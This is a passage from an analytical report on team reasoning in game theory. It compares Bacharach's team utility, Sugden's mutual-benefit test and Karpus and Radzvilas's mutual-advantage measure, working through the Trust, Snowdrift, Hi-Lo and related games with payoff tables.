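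In Bacharach's theory, a player who comes to see the game as a problem for "us" also gets some sense of how likely another person is to see it that way. He used the model to explain why cooperation and defection are both common in one-off experiments. In the model, people who have the "we" frame cooperate and the rest defect.

This explanation predicts that, in the version with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, even people who identify with the pair will defect if ω is below 1/2. The proportion who cooperate should therefore be either zero or at least half (own arithmetic). If 45 per cent cooperated, which would be an ordinary figure for a Prisoner's Dilemma, something in the model would have to change. Perhaps people who identify with the pair don't aim to maximise the average payoff, or perhaps they don't all have the same estimate of ω.

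### Cooperating with a likely defector

Sugden uses a game with the following payoffs to argue that Bacharach's theory misses something important about cooperation. He calls it the Dilemma Game.

| | Second player: cooperate | Second player: defect |
|---|---|---|
| First player: cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| First player: defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the first player wants the largest total and thinks her partner will cooperate with probability q. If she cooperates, the total is 2 when he cooperates and 1 when he defects, so the expected total is 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. If she defects, the total is 1 when he cooperates and 0 when he defects, so the expected total is q. Cooperating therefore raises the expected total by 1, whatever q is. Her own expected payoff from cooperating is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is negative whenever q is below 1/2, although she could guarantee herself 0 by defecting.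 The table gives the expected payoffs at three values of q (own arithmetic).

| Partner's chance of cooperating | If she cooperates: her payoff, his payoff, total | If she defects: her payoff, his payoff, total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.8, 1.9, 1.1 | 0.2, −0.1, 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0, 1.5, 1.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8, 1.1, 1.9 | 1.8, −0.9, 0.9 |

In every row, cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 and raises his by 2. Someone who wants the largest total will therefore always cooperate, even when she is nearly certain that he won't.

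Sugden objects that this leaves reciprocity no role in motivating cooperation. He distinguishes the collective interest of a team, considered as a single entity, from the common interests of its members. A player who cooperates with someone who will almost certainly defect may serve the team's collective interest, but she can hardly intend that both of them will benefit. He therefore makes team reasoning depend on assurance.

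A defender of Bacharach can reply that reciprocity matters earlier, in whether a player comes to identify with the team. Someone who suspects that her partner will double-cross her may never see the game as a problem for "us", and then she will defect. This is plausible as psychology, but it does not help a player who already identifies with the pair and then learns that her partner probably doesn't, because under the theory she should still cooperate. It is also of little use to a designer, whose agent will have no such suspicion unless the designer builds it in, which would amount to adding Sugden's requirement of assurance.

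The defender could instead change the function, since Bacharach never insisted on the sum. Suppose the team's utility is the total minus half the difference between the two payoffs. This is still Paretian, because an extra unit for one member raises the total by 1 and widens the difference by at most 1. In the Dilemma Game, mutual cooperation is worth 2, mutual defection 0, and cooperation by only one player 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The cooperative protocol is then best only if ω is at least 1/3 (own arithmetic). So a team utility function can make cooperation depend on what the partner is likely to do. But the player withholds cooperation because unequal outcomes are bad for the team, not out of reciprocity, and she would regard exploiting her partner as just as bad as being exploited.

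The defender can also accept the conclusion. If two branches of a charity draw on the same budget, and one can give the other £2 at a cost of £1, it should do so whether or not the other would do the same. A total-payoff reasoner treats every Dilemma Game this way, which is reasonable if both members want to maximise the total.

Even then, the calculation treats q, the partner's probability of cooperating, as fixed. A self-interested partner who knows that she will cooperate regardless gets 2 by defecting and only 1 by cooperating, so he defects and the total is 1. If he expected her to cooperate only when she had good reason to think that he would, he might cooperate too, for a total of 2 (own arithmetic). An agent that wants the largest total could therefore do better by being known to cooperate only conditionally, although in any single game with q fixed it should cooperate.

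## Testing an outcome for mutual benefit: Sugden's definition

Sugden replaces the team utility function with a test that a joint action must pass, so as to serve the common interests of a team's members and not only its collective interest. *Mutual advantage, conventions and team reasoning* (Sugden 2011) first sketched this idea. In it, Sugden likened the usual theorist of team reasoning to a coach who tells players how to reach a shared aim. He preferred the role of a neutral chair in a negotiation, who looks for terms each party can accept. His 2014 paper, which some later works date to 2015, corrects parts of the sketch and supplies exact definitions.

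### The test for two players

In a two-player game, a joint action passes Sugden's test if it gives each player strictly more than her maximin level. He calls such a joint action a "mutually beneficial practice". If s\* is the joint action, uᵢ(s\*) is player i's payoff from it and mᵢ is her maximin level, the test is

u₁(s\*) > m₁ and u₂(s\*) > m₂.

Three of his games have the same moves. Player A first chooses whether to hold or send. If she holds, the game ends. If she sends, player B chooses whether to keep or return. The table lists A's payoff first and includes totals calculated for this report.

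| | Trust Game | Market Game | Confidence Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holds | 0, 0 (total 0) | 0, 0 (total 0) | 0, 0 (total 0) |
| A sends, B keeps | −1, 5 (total 4) | −1, −1 (total −2) | −5, 0 (total −5) |
| A sends, B returns | 2, 2 (total 4) | 2, 2 (total 4) | 2, −2 (total 0) |

Every maximin level here is 0. A can secure 0 by holding and might lose by sending. B can always avoid a negative payoff, but he cannot stop A from holding, which leaves him with 0.

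In the Trust Game, sending is like investing one unit of money in an activity that earns a net surplus of four. If B returns, A gets her unit back and the two split the surplus. If B keeps, he takes A's unit and the whole surplus. The total is 4 either way, so two people who want the largest total agree that A should send but have no reason to care what B does next. If keeping paid B 5.10 instead of 5, they would want him to keep (own arithmetic). Only sending and returning passes Sugden's test, because A ends up below her maximin level if B keeps.

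The tie comes from using the sum, and some other team utility functions avoid it. Subtracting half the difference between the payoffs from the total, as in the Dilemma Game above, gives 4 for returning and 4 − 3 = 1 for keeping (own arithmetic). So a follower of Bacharach can also condemn the betrayal, provided she chooses her function with such cases in mind.

In the Confidence Game, the largest total is 0, and the players can reach it either by leaving each other alone or by moving 2 from B to A. No joint action passes Sugden's test, so the two players have nothing to do as a team. In the Market Game, sending and returning is in each player's self-interest, produces the largest total and passes Sugden's test.

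### What B repays

Sugden designed these games to ask what it means for B to repay A's trust. Altruism or a dislike of inequality could make B return, but both motives concern only the final payoffs, so B would act the same way if he had faced the choice without anyone having trusted him.

Another explanation is that people feel guilty about disappointing others. By sending, A shows that she expects B to return, and he would rather not let her down. The Confidence Game counts against this explanation. There, A's sending shows the same expectation, but B would lose 2 by meeting it, and he might reasonably think A was trying a confidence trick.

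Matthew Rabin's 1993 theory of reciprocity has a different problem. It assumes that people repay kindness with kindness, and that being kind means giving up some of one's own payoff to benefit someone else. If A is sure that B will return, sending gives her 2 instead of 0, so she gives up nothing. B then has no kindness to repay, so he keeps. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2023), in *Voluntary Interaction and the Principle of Mutual Benefit*, call this the "Paradox of Trust". They acknowledge that Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger changed the definition of kindness in 2004 so that A's trust can count as kind. Isoni and Sugden have argued elsewhere, however, that the change has no convincing psychological rationale.

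On Sugden's own account, A and B each do their part of a joint action that benefits them both. A's expected gain fits this account because both players are supposed to gain.

### Counting gains from the maximin level

Sugden gives two readings of the maximin benchmark. One follows Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, on the reasoning that what a person can be sure of getting whatever others do cannot be a product of cooperation. The other is moral and treats the rules of the game as listing what people may rightfully do. In a model of trade, for example, each person's maximin level is then the value to her of keeping what she already owns.

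The two readings can lead to opposite results. Suppose a robber can shoot his victim whether or not she hands over her money. If being shot is worth −100 to her, her maximin level is −100. His is 0. If she hands over £10 and he lets her go, she gets −10 and he gets 10, so the robbery passes the test. On the moral reading, the robber is not permitted to shoot, so the designer leaves shooting out of the table. The victim can then secure 0 by keeping her money, and the robbery fails (own arithmetic). The result therefore depends on which actions the designer lists, and the formula does not specify which ones to include.

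Sugden measures benefit from each player's maximin level. A more obvious benchmark is what the players would get if each reasoned individually, and Bacharach's idea of strong interdependence uses a comparison of this kind. Sugden rejects it because of the Market Game, where two self-interested players who understand each other already reach payoffs of 2 and 2. By that benchmark, sending and returning would bring no benefit, yet a baker who hands over a loaf and a customer who pays for it can surely see themselves as cooperating. Measured from the maximin level, the exchange benefits both, whatever their motives.

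Where the same behaviour can come from self-interest or from cooperation, Gold and Sugden (2006), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, locate the difference in the reasoning that leads to the action. They use a game in which two people dispute a resource. Each can play dove, which means offering to share and backing down if challenged, or hawk, which means demanding everything and being ready to fight. Two doves get 2 each, a hawk gets 3 against a dove's 0, and two hawks get −5 each. If everyone expects the first person to play hawk and the second to play dove, neither can gain by deviating. Gold and Sugden argue that the core of several philosophical accounts of collective intention would count this as something the two people do together, which it plainly isn't. Sugden's later test correctly rejects it, because the dove gets 0, which she could have secured anyway. Only the joint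 action in which both play dove passes (own arithmetic).

The strict inequality matters there, but it also rules out outcomes that benefit one person and leave the other no worse off. Suppose A can work alone behind a closed gate, which gives her 5 and B 0, or with the gate open, which gives her 5 and B 10. She can also start a joint task that gives her 6 and B 1 if B does his share, and gives both nothing if he doesn't. A's maximin level is 5 and B's is 0. The joint task passes the test, while opening the gate fails because A gains nothing by it, although its total is 15 against 7 (own arithmetic). Sugden could fairly say that opening the gate is a favour and that the test was meant to identify cooperation. But an agent whose only goal was to take part in mutually beneficial practices would have no reason to do the favour.

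*Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit* builds on work by Sugden and Luigino Bruni, who hold that trading partners can intend each other's benefit. *Exchange and Solidarity* accepts that exchange is compatible with mutual assistance, but rejects the conclusion that it is therefore compatible with every attractive ideal of how people should relate to one another when they produce things. One can accept the test as an account of mutual benefit and still think that some teams should aim for more.

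### Larger groups

With three or more players, everyone can gain from a joint action even if one of them contributes nothing. In Sugden's example, the Snowdrift Game, three drivers are stuck in the same drift, each with a shovel. Clearing a way out subtracts a total of 6 from the diggers' payoffs, split equally among them, and adds 4 to every driver's payoff, including that of anyone who waits in the car.

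| Drivers who dig | Each digger gets | Each driver who waits gets | Total (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 |
| One | −2 | 4 | 6 |
| Two | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Three | 2 | – | 6 |

The total is 6 whenever anyone digs, so seven of the eight joint actions tie for the largest total. Each driver's maximin level is 0, since the other two may wait. When only one driver digs, he falls below that level. When A and B dig and C waits, all three are above it, with payoffs of 1, 1 and 4. But Sugden denies that the benefit is mutual, because C gains from A and B's work, while they gain nothing from what C does.

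He therefore sets two conditions for a joint action s\* in a game with any number of players:

1. Each player gets strictly more from s\* than her maximin level.
2. Every subgroup benefits from the participation of everybody outside it.

The second condition requires defining when a subgroup benefits from the others' participation. Let G be any subgroup that contains at least one player but not all of them. Suppose its members do their parts of s\* while everyone else may do anything, and let vⱼ be the lowest payoff that member j could then receive. G benefits from the others' participation if uⱼ(s\*) ≥ vⱼ for every member j, with strict inequality for at least one.

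The subgroup of A and B can guarantee each member 1 by digging, even if C waits. In the joint action where C does wait, they each get exactly 1, so they do not benefit from C's participation and the condition fails. If all three dig, A and B each get 2 instead of the guaranteed 1. A single driver also gets 2, compared with the −2 he would risk if he dug and the others waited. Only the joint action in which all three dig passes the test.

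A total-payoff reasoner might still dig. If she digs, the total is 6 whatever the others do, and if she waits, it could be 0 (own arithmetic). So uncertainty about what the others will do can lead three such reasoners to the outcome Sugden favours. But they would be just as content with a reliable arrangement in which A and B always dug and C never did.

The condition on subgroups makes no difference in a two-player game. No action guarantees a player more than her maximin level, so if she gets more than that level, she also gets more than the worst that could follow from her own action. If both players get more than their maximin levels, each therefore benefits from the other's participation.

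The definition also does not require everyone to benefit from everyone else. Sugden imagines a version of the Snowdrift Game in which A's digging helps only A and B, B's helps only B and C, and C's helps only C and A. A gets nothing from B's work, but every subgroup still gets something from the drivers outside it, so the joint action passes the test.

The condition is too strict, though, when a group has one more helper than it needs. Suppose three people can push a car out of a ditch, any two are strong enough, and a third makes the work no lighter. Each person gains 4 if the car moves and loses 1 by pushing. If all three push, they get 3 each, but any two could have guaranteed themselves 3 without the third, so the joint action fails the condition. If only two push, it fails for the same reason. No joint action in this game passes, although all three people could be better off (own arithmetic).

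Sugden suggests a way round a similar problem in the Snowdrift Game. A and B can take C's waiting as given, knowing that C is free riding, and treat the rest as a game between the two of them, in which digging together benefits both. The same approach would get the car out of the ditch, but A and B must first somehow agree that they are the pair, rather than A and C.

### The schema, premise by premise

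Passing the test does not yet give anyone a reason to act. Sugden supplies that in what he calls the Schema of Cooperative Team Reasoning, an argument that each player can go through on her own. In slightly simplified form:

1. We have common reason to believe that s\* is a mutually beneficial practice.
2. We have reciprocal reason to believe that each player will do her part of s\*.
3. We have reciprocal reason to believe that each player endorses this schema and acts on it.
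4. So I should do my part of s\*, or take some other action that is certain to be at least as good for everybody.

Common reason to believe something means that each player has reason to believe it, each has reason to believe that the others have reason to believe it, and so on. Reciprocal reason to believe is the same except that it leaves out each player's beliefs about herself. Sugden needs this distinction because the player is still deciding what to do. Two people who have cooperated in every previous Dilemma Game have good reason to expect each other to cooperate again, but each can still ask whether she ought to cooperate this time.

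In the Trust Game, the test establishes premise 1 for sending and returning. Premise 2 might rest on how this pair, or others from the same population, have played before. If A and B also each have reason to think the other endorses the schema, A sends as her part of the joint action and B returns as his.

Premise 3 is needed even though B already expects A to send or has seen her do it. Sugden considers a "Simple Schema" without this premise, in which a person commits herself to doing her part in a mutually beneficial practice whenever she can expect the others to do theirs. He finds it an intelligible moral principle, but B could follow it without asking why A had sent, so his returning would not repay her trust.

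Sugden compares premise 3 to a contract that takes effect only when both parties have signed. The first person to sign makes a real commitment, but she owes nothing until the other signs. Assurance makes cooperation conditional in the same way. In the Dilemma Game, the schema gives a player no reason to cooperate if she endorses it but learns that her partner probably doesn't. Bacharach's team member, by contrast, would still cooperate if the team's goal were the sum of the players' payoffs.

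Sugden does not say how strong the assurance must be, but a designer would have to specify it. One possible minimum is that a player should expect to gain by taking part. If B returns with probability r, sending gives A an expected payoff of 2r − (1 − r) = 3r − 1, which is above her maximin level only when r is greater than 1/3. In the Dilemma Game, the threshold is 1/2. A player who wanted the largest total would send in the Trust Game at any value of r, because sending gives a total of 4 whatever B does (own arithmetic).

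### Lo-Lo and existing practices

In Hi-Lo, both (Hi, Hi) and (Lo, Lo) pass the test. Karpus and Radzvilas object that the test does not exclude inefficient outcomes or rank the outcomes that pass. They calculate that the equilibrium in which both players randomise also passes, since it pays each player 2/3. This is true only if the maximin level is calculated without randomisation. If a player can randomise to secure a payoff, her maximin level is also 2/3, so this equilibrium fails, while (Lo, Lo) still passes (own arithmetic).

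Sugden wants inefficient practices to be able to pass his test. His example is the informal conventions about who gives way to whom on the road. A driver who has learned these conventions can easily see that they benefit everyone, but she could not have worked them out by thinking about traffic, and there is no guarantee that they are the best possible. Suppose a million drivers follow one set of priority rules and engineers find another that would be slightly better for all of them. Perhaps 999,999 of the drivers could gain by switching together, whatever the last one did. Sugden still wants to call the present rules mutually beneficial, so in his condition on subgroups he takes the members' participation as given and does not consider what they could have achieved by some other plan.

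This is a good reply for roads. A driver who follows the engineers' better rules on her own will cause accidents, and a player who chooses Hi among people who always choose Lo will get nothing. Premise 2 settles what the test leaves open by selecting the practice that people actually follow.

It also means that team reasoners can keep choosing Lo. Suppose two players come from a population in which everyone has always chosen Lo, and both endorse the schema. All three premises hold for (Lo, Lo), so each of them chooses Lo and gets 1. The exception in the conclusion doesn't change this, because a player who switched to Hi would leave both with 0 if the other stayed with Lo. In Bacharach's theory, two players who know that they both identify with the pair choose Hi, whatever other people have done before, and get 2 each (own arithmetic).

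Strangers with no practice to follow cannot use the test to choose between (Hi, Hi) and (Lo, Lo). Both outcomes satisfy premise 1, but premise 2 requires a reason to expect one of them, and the test cannot provide it. Best-response reasoning got stuck at a similar point. Sugden grants that Bacharach's account works well in Hi-Lo, where hardly anyone could dispute what is best for the team. He objects that most games are not like this, and that experiments show that independent reasoning about the best outcome explains coordination in some games but not in others. Still, the missing expectation is a serious gap for an agent that meets unfamiliar partners. Its designer would have to add a ranking or some other way to predict which practice a partner will follow.

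The test also sets no condition on how the players divide the gains, so a practice can pass while giving nearly everything to one side. Suppose B could also return just enough in the Trust Game to leave A with 0.01 and himself with 3.99. Both players are above 0, so this passes, as the equal split does (own arithmetic). In the 2011 sketch, Sugden required the gains to be distributed "reasonably fairly" but did not define this. In 2014, he says one could probably add minimum standards of fairness, but sets the issue aside. He does not want to demand perfect fairness, since people who follow existing practices cannot be expected to have chosen the fairest one available.

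### Voluntary interactions

Sugden restated his view in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage* as the Principle of Mutual Benefit, which Isoni and colleagues have formalized. The principle applies to people who have chosen to deal with each other. If there are common expectations about how people behave in that kind of dealing, each person should meet them as long as the others do.

In their example, a passenger decides whether to signal a taxi, and the driver decides whether to stop. During the ride the driver is courteous or rude, and at the end the passenger tips or doesn't. Suppose drivers are almost always courteous and passengers almost always tip them. A passenger then ought to tip if her driver is courteous, but owes no tip if he is rude. The principle doesn't oblige her to signal or him to stop, however much the other would gain. A driver who reasoned by total payoff would have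 to stop whenever the passenger's gain exceeded his own loss.

The benchmark is now an outside option, which is what each person gets if the interaction never begins. Everyone must have the chance to refuse, nobody may use threats or promises to get another person to enter, and the outside option must not depend on what anyone else decides. These conditions exclude the robber's case, because the victim had no chance to refuse. In other cases they change less than it might seem, because each player's outside option equals her maximin level in the game as a whole. She can secure that option by staying out, and she cannot secure anything better because the others can stay out too (own derivation).

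If a person knows what normally happens in a taxi and chooses to take one, Isoni and colleagues count her as benefiting from the ride. They do not use payoffs to decide whether someone benefits, so a designer could apply their test without putting a number on anyone's interests. But the designer would need an established practice and partners who were really free to decline, and the players in a one-off Hi-Lo have neither.

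The restatement also leaves out intentions, so a passenger should tip a courteous driver even if he was courteous only to get the tip. This makes the restatement closer to the Simple Schema than to the schema Sugden defended in 2014, although Isoni and colleagues say that one can interpret following the principle as a form of team reasoning. The change is probably an improvement for an agent dealing with strangers, because the agent can observe what a partner does more easily than why.

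### Whether a gain for everyone is a reason to join

Someone who understands the schema may still ask why she should endorse it. *Why Should We Team Reason?* (Browne 2018) examines an argument by the philosopher Susan Hurley that individuals have rational grounds for joining a team. Browne argues that people can often get the advantages of coordination without joining a team, and often do better by continuing to reason as individuals. She also raises the more general problem that the conditions that would make it rational for a team member to use team reasoning make it unnecessary to join a team.

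Sugden's schema seems especially open to this objection, because premise 2 supplies the belief that best-response reasoning lacked. Once a player in Hi-Lo has reason to expect Hi from her partner, Hi is her best response. In the Trust Game, if A has reason to think that B will return, sending gives her 2 instead of 0, so she can decide to send without team reasoning. Assurance does not make team reasoning redundant for B, but following it leaves B with less, because once A has sent, B gets 5 by keeping and only 2 by returning.

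One answer is that B does better if A knows he is the sort of person who returns, because she then sends and he gets 2 instead of 0. This gives him a reason to have that reputation, or a visible disposition that he cannot drop at will, but no self-interested reason to return in a single anonymous game once A has sent. Sugden himself answers by questioning why individual rationality should have a privileged place. He claims only that a player might endorse the schema and would then regard it as valid, not that it is valid for everyone. That position is consistent, but it will not persuade someone who has not yet endorsed the schema.

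A practice that passes the test still leaves each member with more than she could have secured alone, provided everyone does their part. Maximising the total does not guarantee this. If A knows that she will move first in the Trust Game, she has a reason to want a team that aims at mutual benefit, because she would get 2 with it and 0 with no team. A team that maximises the total might leave her with −1. If a fair draw decided who moved first, this advantage of mutual benefit would disappear, because the average of −1 and 5 is also 2 (own arithmetic). Without such a draw, A could reasonably refuse to join a team that was indifferent between the two outcomes.

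## Ranking outcomes by mutual advantage: Karpus and Radzvilas's measure

Both (Hi, Hi) and (Lo, Lo) pass Sugden's test, as does any division of the gains that leaves everyone with something. Karpus and Radzvilas keep his idea that every member of a team should gain, and add a way of measuring how much. The team then chooses the outcome with the highest score.

In *Team Reasoning and a Rank-Based Function of Team's Interests*, Karpus and Radzvilas (2014) had earlier proposed a rule based on players' rankings of the outcomes. They compare maximising the average payoff to utilitarianism. Critics accuse utilitarianism of ignoring the separateness of persons, because one person's gain does not make up for another's loss. Similarly, a team member could reasonably refuse to join in a plan that did too little for her. If she is willing to make sacrifices for the others, her payoffs should already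 reflect this, and Karpus and Radzvilas think strangers in a one-off game are unlikely to make such sacrifices.

### How the score works

1. For each player, choose a reference point, which is the payoff from which to count her gains.
2. Find the best payoff she gets anywhere in the game.
3. Her individual advantage from an outcome is the share of this possible gain that she obtains: her payoff minus the reference point, divided by her best payoff minus the reference point.
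4. The outcome's mutual advantage is the smallest individual advantage that any player gets from it.
5. Among the outcomes that give every player at least her maximin level, choose the one with the greatest mutual advantage.

If player i has payoff uᵢ(s) from the joint action s, reference point rᵢ and best payoff bᵢ, her individual advantage is

aᵢ(s) = (uᵢ(s) − rᵢ) / (bᵢ − rᵢ),

and the mutual advantage of s is the smallest aᵢ(s) across the players.

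In Karpus and Radzvilas's illustration, two players each have a reference point of 0 and a best payoff of 100. An outcome that gives them payoffs of 30 and 20 has 20 units of mutual advantage, because both players gain at least that much. The first player's additional 10 units don't count as mutual advantage because they benefit only that player.

Those 10 units therefore don't affect the score. An outcome that gives both players 21 ranks above one that gives them 100 and 20, although one player gets 79 less and the other only 1 more (own arithmetic). The player who gets 79 less might complain that this team, too, does too little for her.

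In Hi-Lo, if both players count their gains from 0, (Hi, Hi) scores 1 and (Lo, Lo) scores 1/2, so the measure ranks the two outcomes, which Sugden's test did not. In the Trust Game, it also ranks the even split above the one that leaves A with 0.01 and B with 3.99. B's best payoff is 5, so the even split gives him 2/5 of his possible gain and scores 0.4. The uneven split's score depends heavily on A's reference point. If she counts from her maximin level of 0, it scores only 0.005, because she gets 0.01 out of a possible 2. If she counts from −1, her worst payoff, it scores 1.01/3, or about 0.34, which is not far below the even split (own arithmetic).

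### Where to start counting gains

Karpus and Radzvilas discuss three reference points without insisting on one.

A player could measure her gains from her worst payoff in the game. One reason to do this is that the players could bring about any outcome in the table by acting together. However, rational players would never reach some of those outcomes, so they may be a poor basis for deciding what counts as a gain.

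This suggests leaving out outcomes that best-response reasoning cannot justify. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the other players might do, given that they are also rational. An action is strictly dominated if some alternative gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In a two-player game, the rationalizable actions are those left after repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions until none remain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this removes cooperation for both players. Each player's worst rationalizable payoff is then 1, from mutual defection, whereas her worst payoff overall is 0.

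Karpus and Radzvilas give two reasons for using best-response reasoning to set the reference point, even though their theory is meant to replace that reasoning. First, players may begin by reasoning individually and turn to mutual advantage only when that leaves them with several possible solutions. They would then judge any gain against what individual reasoning had led them to expect. Second, a reference point marks what is good or bad for one individual, so individual reasoning is a suitable way to set it.

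The other candidate is the player's maximin level, which is closest to Sugden's view. It also makes the separate condition in step 5 unnecessary, because any outcome that leaves someone below her maximin level scores below 0. Some outcome always gives everyone at least that level, and so scores at least 0.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation scores 2/3 if the players count from their worst payoffs and 1/2 if they use either of the alternative reference points, but it ranks first in every case (own arithmetic). A designer who tested the measure only on this game and Hi-Lo could easily conclude that the choice of reference point matters little.

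### The High Maximin game

Karpus and Radzvilas devised the following game, in which the reference point changes the answer.

| | Second player: L | Second player: R |
|---|---|---|
| First player: U | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player: D | 9, 0 | 9, 10 |

The first player can guarantee herself 9 by choosing D. The second player can guarantee himself only 0, since either of his actions could give him 0. Every action is rationalizable, so each player's worst rationalizable payoff is also their worst payoff overall, which is 0. Both have a best payoff of 10. The table gives the results when neither player randomizes (own arithmetic).

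| Outcome | Total | Score, counting from 0 and 0 | Score, counting from the maximin levels, 9 and 0 | Passes Sugden's test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (U, L) | 11 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| (U, R) | 0 | 0 | −9 | No |
| (D, L) | 9 | 0 | 0 | No |
| (D, R) | 19 | 0.9 | 0 | No |

If both players count from 0, (D, R) gives the first player 9/10 of her possible gain and the second player all of his, so it wins with a score of 0.9. If they count from their maximin levels, the first player gains nothing from (D, R), because she can guarantee herself 9 anyway. (U, L) then wins, because it gives her the one unit she can gain above 9 and gives the second player a tenth of his possible gain. Sugden's test also accepts only (U, L), while (D, R) has the largest total payoff.

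"Mutual advantage" therefore has more than one definition. When Sugden's account and the largest-total criterion disagree, Karpus and Radzvilas's measure can match either one, depending on the reference point.

The two results differ because one concerns whether each player gains by cooperating and the other whether each player does well in the game. (D, R) fails the first test, since the first player would do just as well with a partner who ignored her, but it is clearly better on the second. Karpus and Radzvilas are willing to call it mutually advantageous because a payoff a player could have secured alone may still be close to the best she could hope for.

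(D, R) looks like the more sensible choice for the pair. It is also safer for the first player, who gets nothing if she chooses U and her partner chooses R. But a designer who prefers (D, R) for these reasons gives up Sugden's requirement that everyone gain from the cooperation.

Counting from the maximin level also makes the result sensitive to small changes in the first player's payoff, because her range is only one unit. If (D, R) gave her 9.2 instead of 9, it would score 0.2 and beat (U, L). If her payoff there stayed at 9, raising the second player's from 10 to 1,000 would leave the score at 0, because her share would still be 0 (own arithmetic).

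### What the measure guarantees

Karpus and Radzvilas prove two properties that hold for any of their reference points, provided that nobody's reference point equals her best payoff.

In a finite game, the measure always selects at least one outcome. If every player chooses her maximin action, each gets at least her maximin level, so at least one joint action meets the condition in step 5. Among the joint actions that do, at least one must have the highest score.

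The measure also never selects an outcome when another is better for everyone. Suppose it selected x even though y gave every player a higher payoff. Since x gives everyone at least her maximin level, so does y. Each player's reference point and best payoff are the same for both outcomes, so her individual advantage is greater at y than at x. The smallest advantage at y is therefore greater than the smallest at x, so x cannot have the highest score.

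This guarantee is weaker than Bacharach's Paretian condition, which also covers cases where one outcome is better for some members and worse for none. In *Strategic Interdependence, Hypothetical Bargaining, and Mutual Advantage in Non-Cooperative Games*, Radzvilas (2016) gives a game in which two players try to choose the same one of three options. The three matches have payoffs of (10, 8), (8, 10) and (8, 9), and a mismatch gives both players nothing. All three matches score 0.8, although (8, 10) is better than (8, 9) for the second player and no worse for the first.

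The same thing happens in the High Maximin game if players can randomise and count their gains from 0. The measure then selects any outcome in which the first player chooses D and the second chooses L with a probability of at most 1/10. Karpus and Radzvilas don't see this as a problem, since the first player knows what to do and the second can pick any of these probabilities. But the second player expects 10 if he never chooses L and only 9 if he chooses it with probability 1/10, while the first player gets 9 either way (own arithmetic).

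A designer could fix this by comparing the next-smallest shares whenever the smallest shares are equal. In Radzvilas's game, this rules out the match that pays 8 and 9, because its larger share is 0.9 and the larger share in each of the other two matches is 1. Those two matches remain tied (own arithmetic).

Radzvilas draws a different lesson from his game. He suggests that a shift to team reasoning may change what motivates a person, even though the theory is supposed to leave her payoffs unchanged. The first player prefers the match that gives her 10, and the second prefers the one that gives him 10, but if they reason as a team and use the measure, they have to be indifferent between these matches.

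The measure's indifference between those two matches is a weak objection to it, since any team goal will sometimes differ from what a member would choose for herself. It is harder to defend being indifferent between payoffs of (8, 10) and (8, 9), because that benefits neither player.

In *Team reasoning without a hive mind*, Radzvilas and Karpus (2021) return to the relation between the team and its members. They argue that team reasoning is compatible with ontological individualism, which treats individuals as the basic components of social life, and that it should not be represented as a transformation of the players' payoffs. They announce no revision of the measure in the abstract.

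### When the measure gives no answer or a surprising one

If a player is indifferent between all the outcomes, her best payoff equals her reference point, so calculating her individual advantage would mean dividing by zero. Karpus and Radzvilas say that no outcome can then be mutually advantageous to a group that includes her. In a larger group, the others can predict what she will do and look for the best outcome for themselves.

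This leaves two-player teams without guidance in some easy cases. Suppose A can open a gate or leave it shut. B gains 10 if A opens it, and A gets 5 either way. The measure selects nothing. Raising A's payoff from opening the gate by only 0.01, to 5.01, would give that outcome the highest possible score, 1, because both players would then get their best payoff (own arithmetic).

If the reference point is the maximin level, the same problem arises whenever a player can guarantee her highest payoff on her own, even if she cares a great deal about the outcome.

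The measure also needs every player to have a best payoff. Karpus and Radzvilas give the example of firms competing to hire someone. If there is no limit to the salary they could offer, the candidate has no best payoff and the formula cannot be applied. Even with a cap, there would be no highest salary if offers could get ever closer to the cap without reaching it. The designer would then have to use an approximation.

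Like the zero-one rule, the measure is sensitive to options that nobody takes, even ones that no rational player would choose. Suppose two players get 10 and 6 if both choose X, 7 and 10 if both choose Y, and nothing if they differ. Counting from 0, X scores 0.6 and Y scores 0.7, so the team chooses Y. Now suppose the second player also has a third option, Z, which pays him −1 and the first player 20 whatever she chooses. He has no reason to choose it, since X and Y never pay him less than 0. But the first player's best payoff is now 20, so her share of it falls to 0.5 at X and 0.35 at Y. The team switches to X, which is better for her and worse for him (own arithmetic).

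Karpus and Radzvilas offer a version that avoids this by ignoring every outcome that is not rationalizable, both when setting the scales and when choosing. It would discard Z, but also cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, leaving only mutual defection, so nothing would count as mutually advantageous. A designer who wants her agent to cooperate there has to accept that some dominated options will matter.

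### Ties and the expanded Hi-Lo game

Even a sensible ranking may leave several outcomes in first place. Karpus and Radzvilas expand Hi-Lo to three options, with a mismatch still paying nothing:

| | Second player: Hi1 | Second player: Hi2 | Second player: Lo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player: Hi1 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| First player: Hi2 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| First player: Lo | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 9, 9 |

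The measure gives both matches worth 10 a score of 1, and the match worth 9 a score of 0.9. But if nothing distinguishes Hi1 from Hi2, two players who each pick one of them at random will match only half the time, for an expected payoff of 5. They would do better to both choose Lo, the only match worth 9.

Karpus and Radzvilas show how to account for the chance of successful coordination by dividing each outcome's score by the number of outcomes that the players cannot tell apart. Hi1 and Hi2 then score 0.5 each, and Lo scores highest at 0.9. They credit the general idea of counting the chances of coordination to Bardsley and colleagues (2010) and to Marco Faillo and colleagues (2016).

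The division is right for two players if a mismatch leaves both at their reference points. With three players and two tied options, the chance that all three match is 1/4, so dividing by two gives too high a value. If a mismatch between Hi1 and Hi2 gave both players 8, choosing between them at random would have an expected payoff of (10 + 8)/2 = 9, the same as Lo (own arithmetic). Calculating expected payoffs directly is more reliable.

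The correction can also hide ways of coordinating. In one variation, a player who chooses Hi2 while her partner chooses Hi1 gets 8, and the partner gets nothing. The matches pay the same as before, but the players now have a reason to single out Hi2. In another, someone has drawn a star next to the match at Hi1. The players might choose the option with the star, the high-paying option without it, or the only match worth 9. Their choice depends on what each expects the other to notice, which may depend on their culture or local norms.

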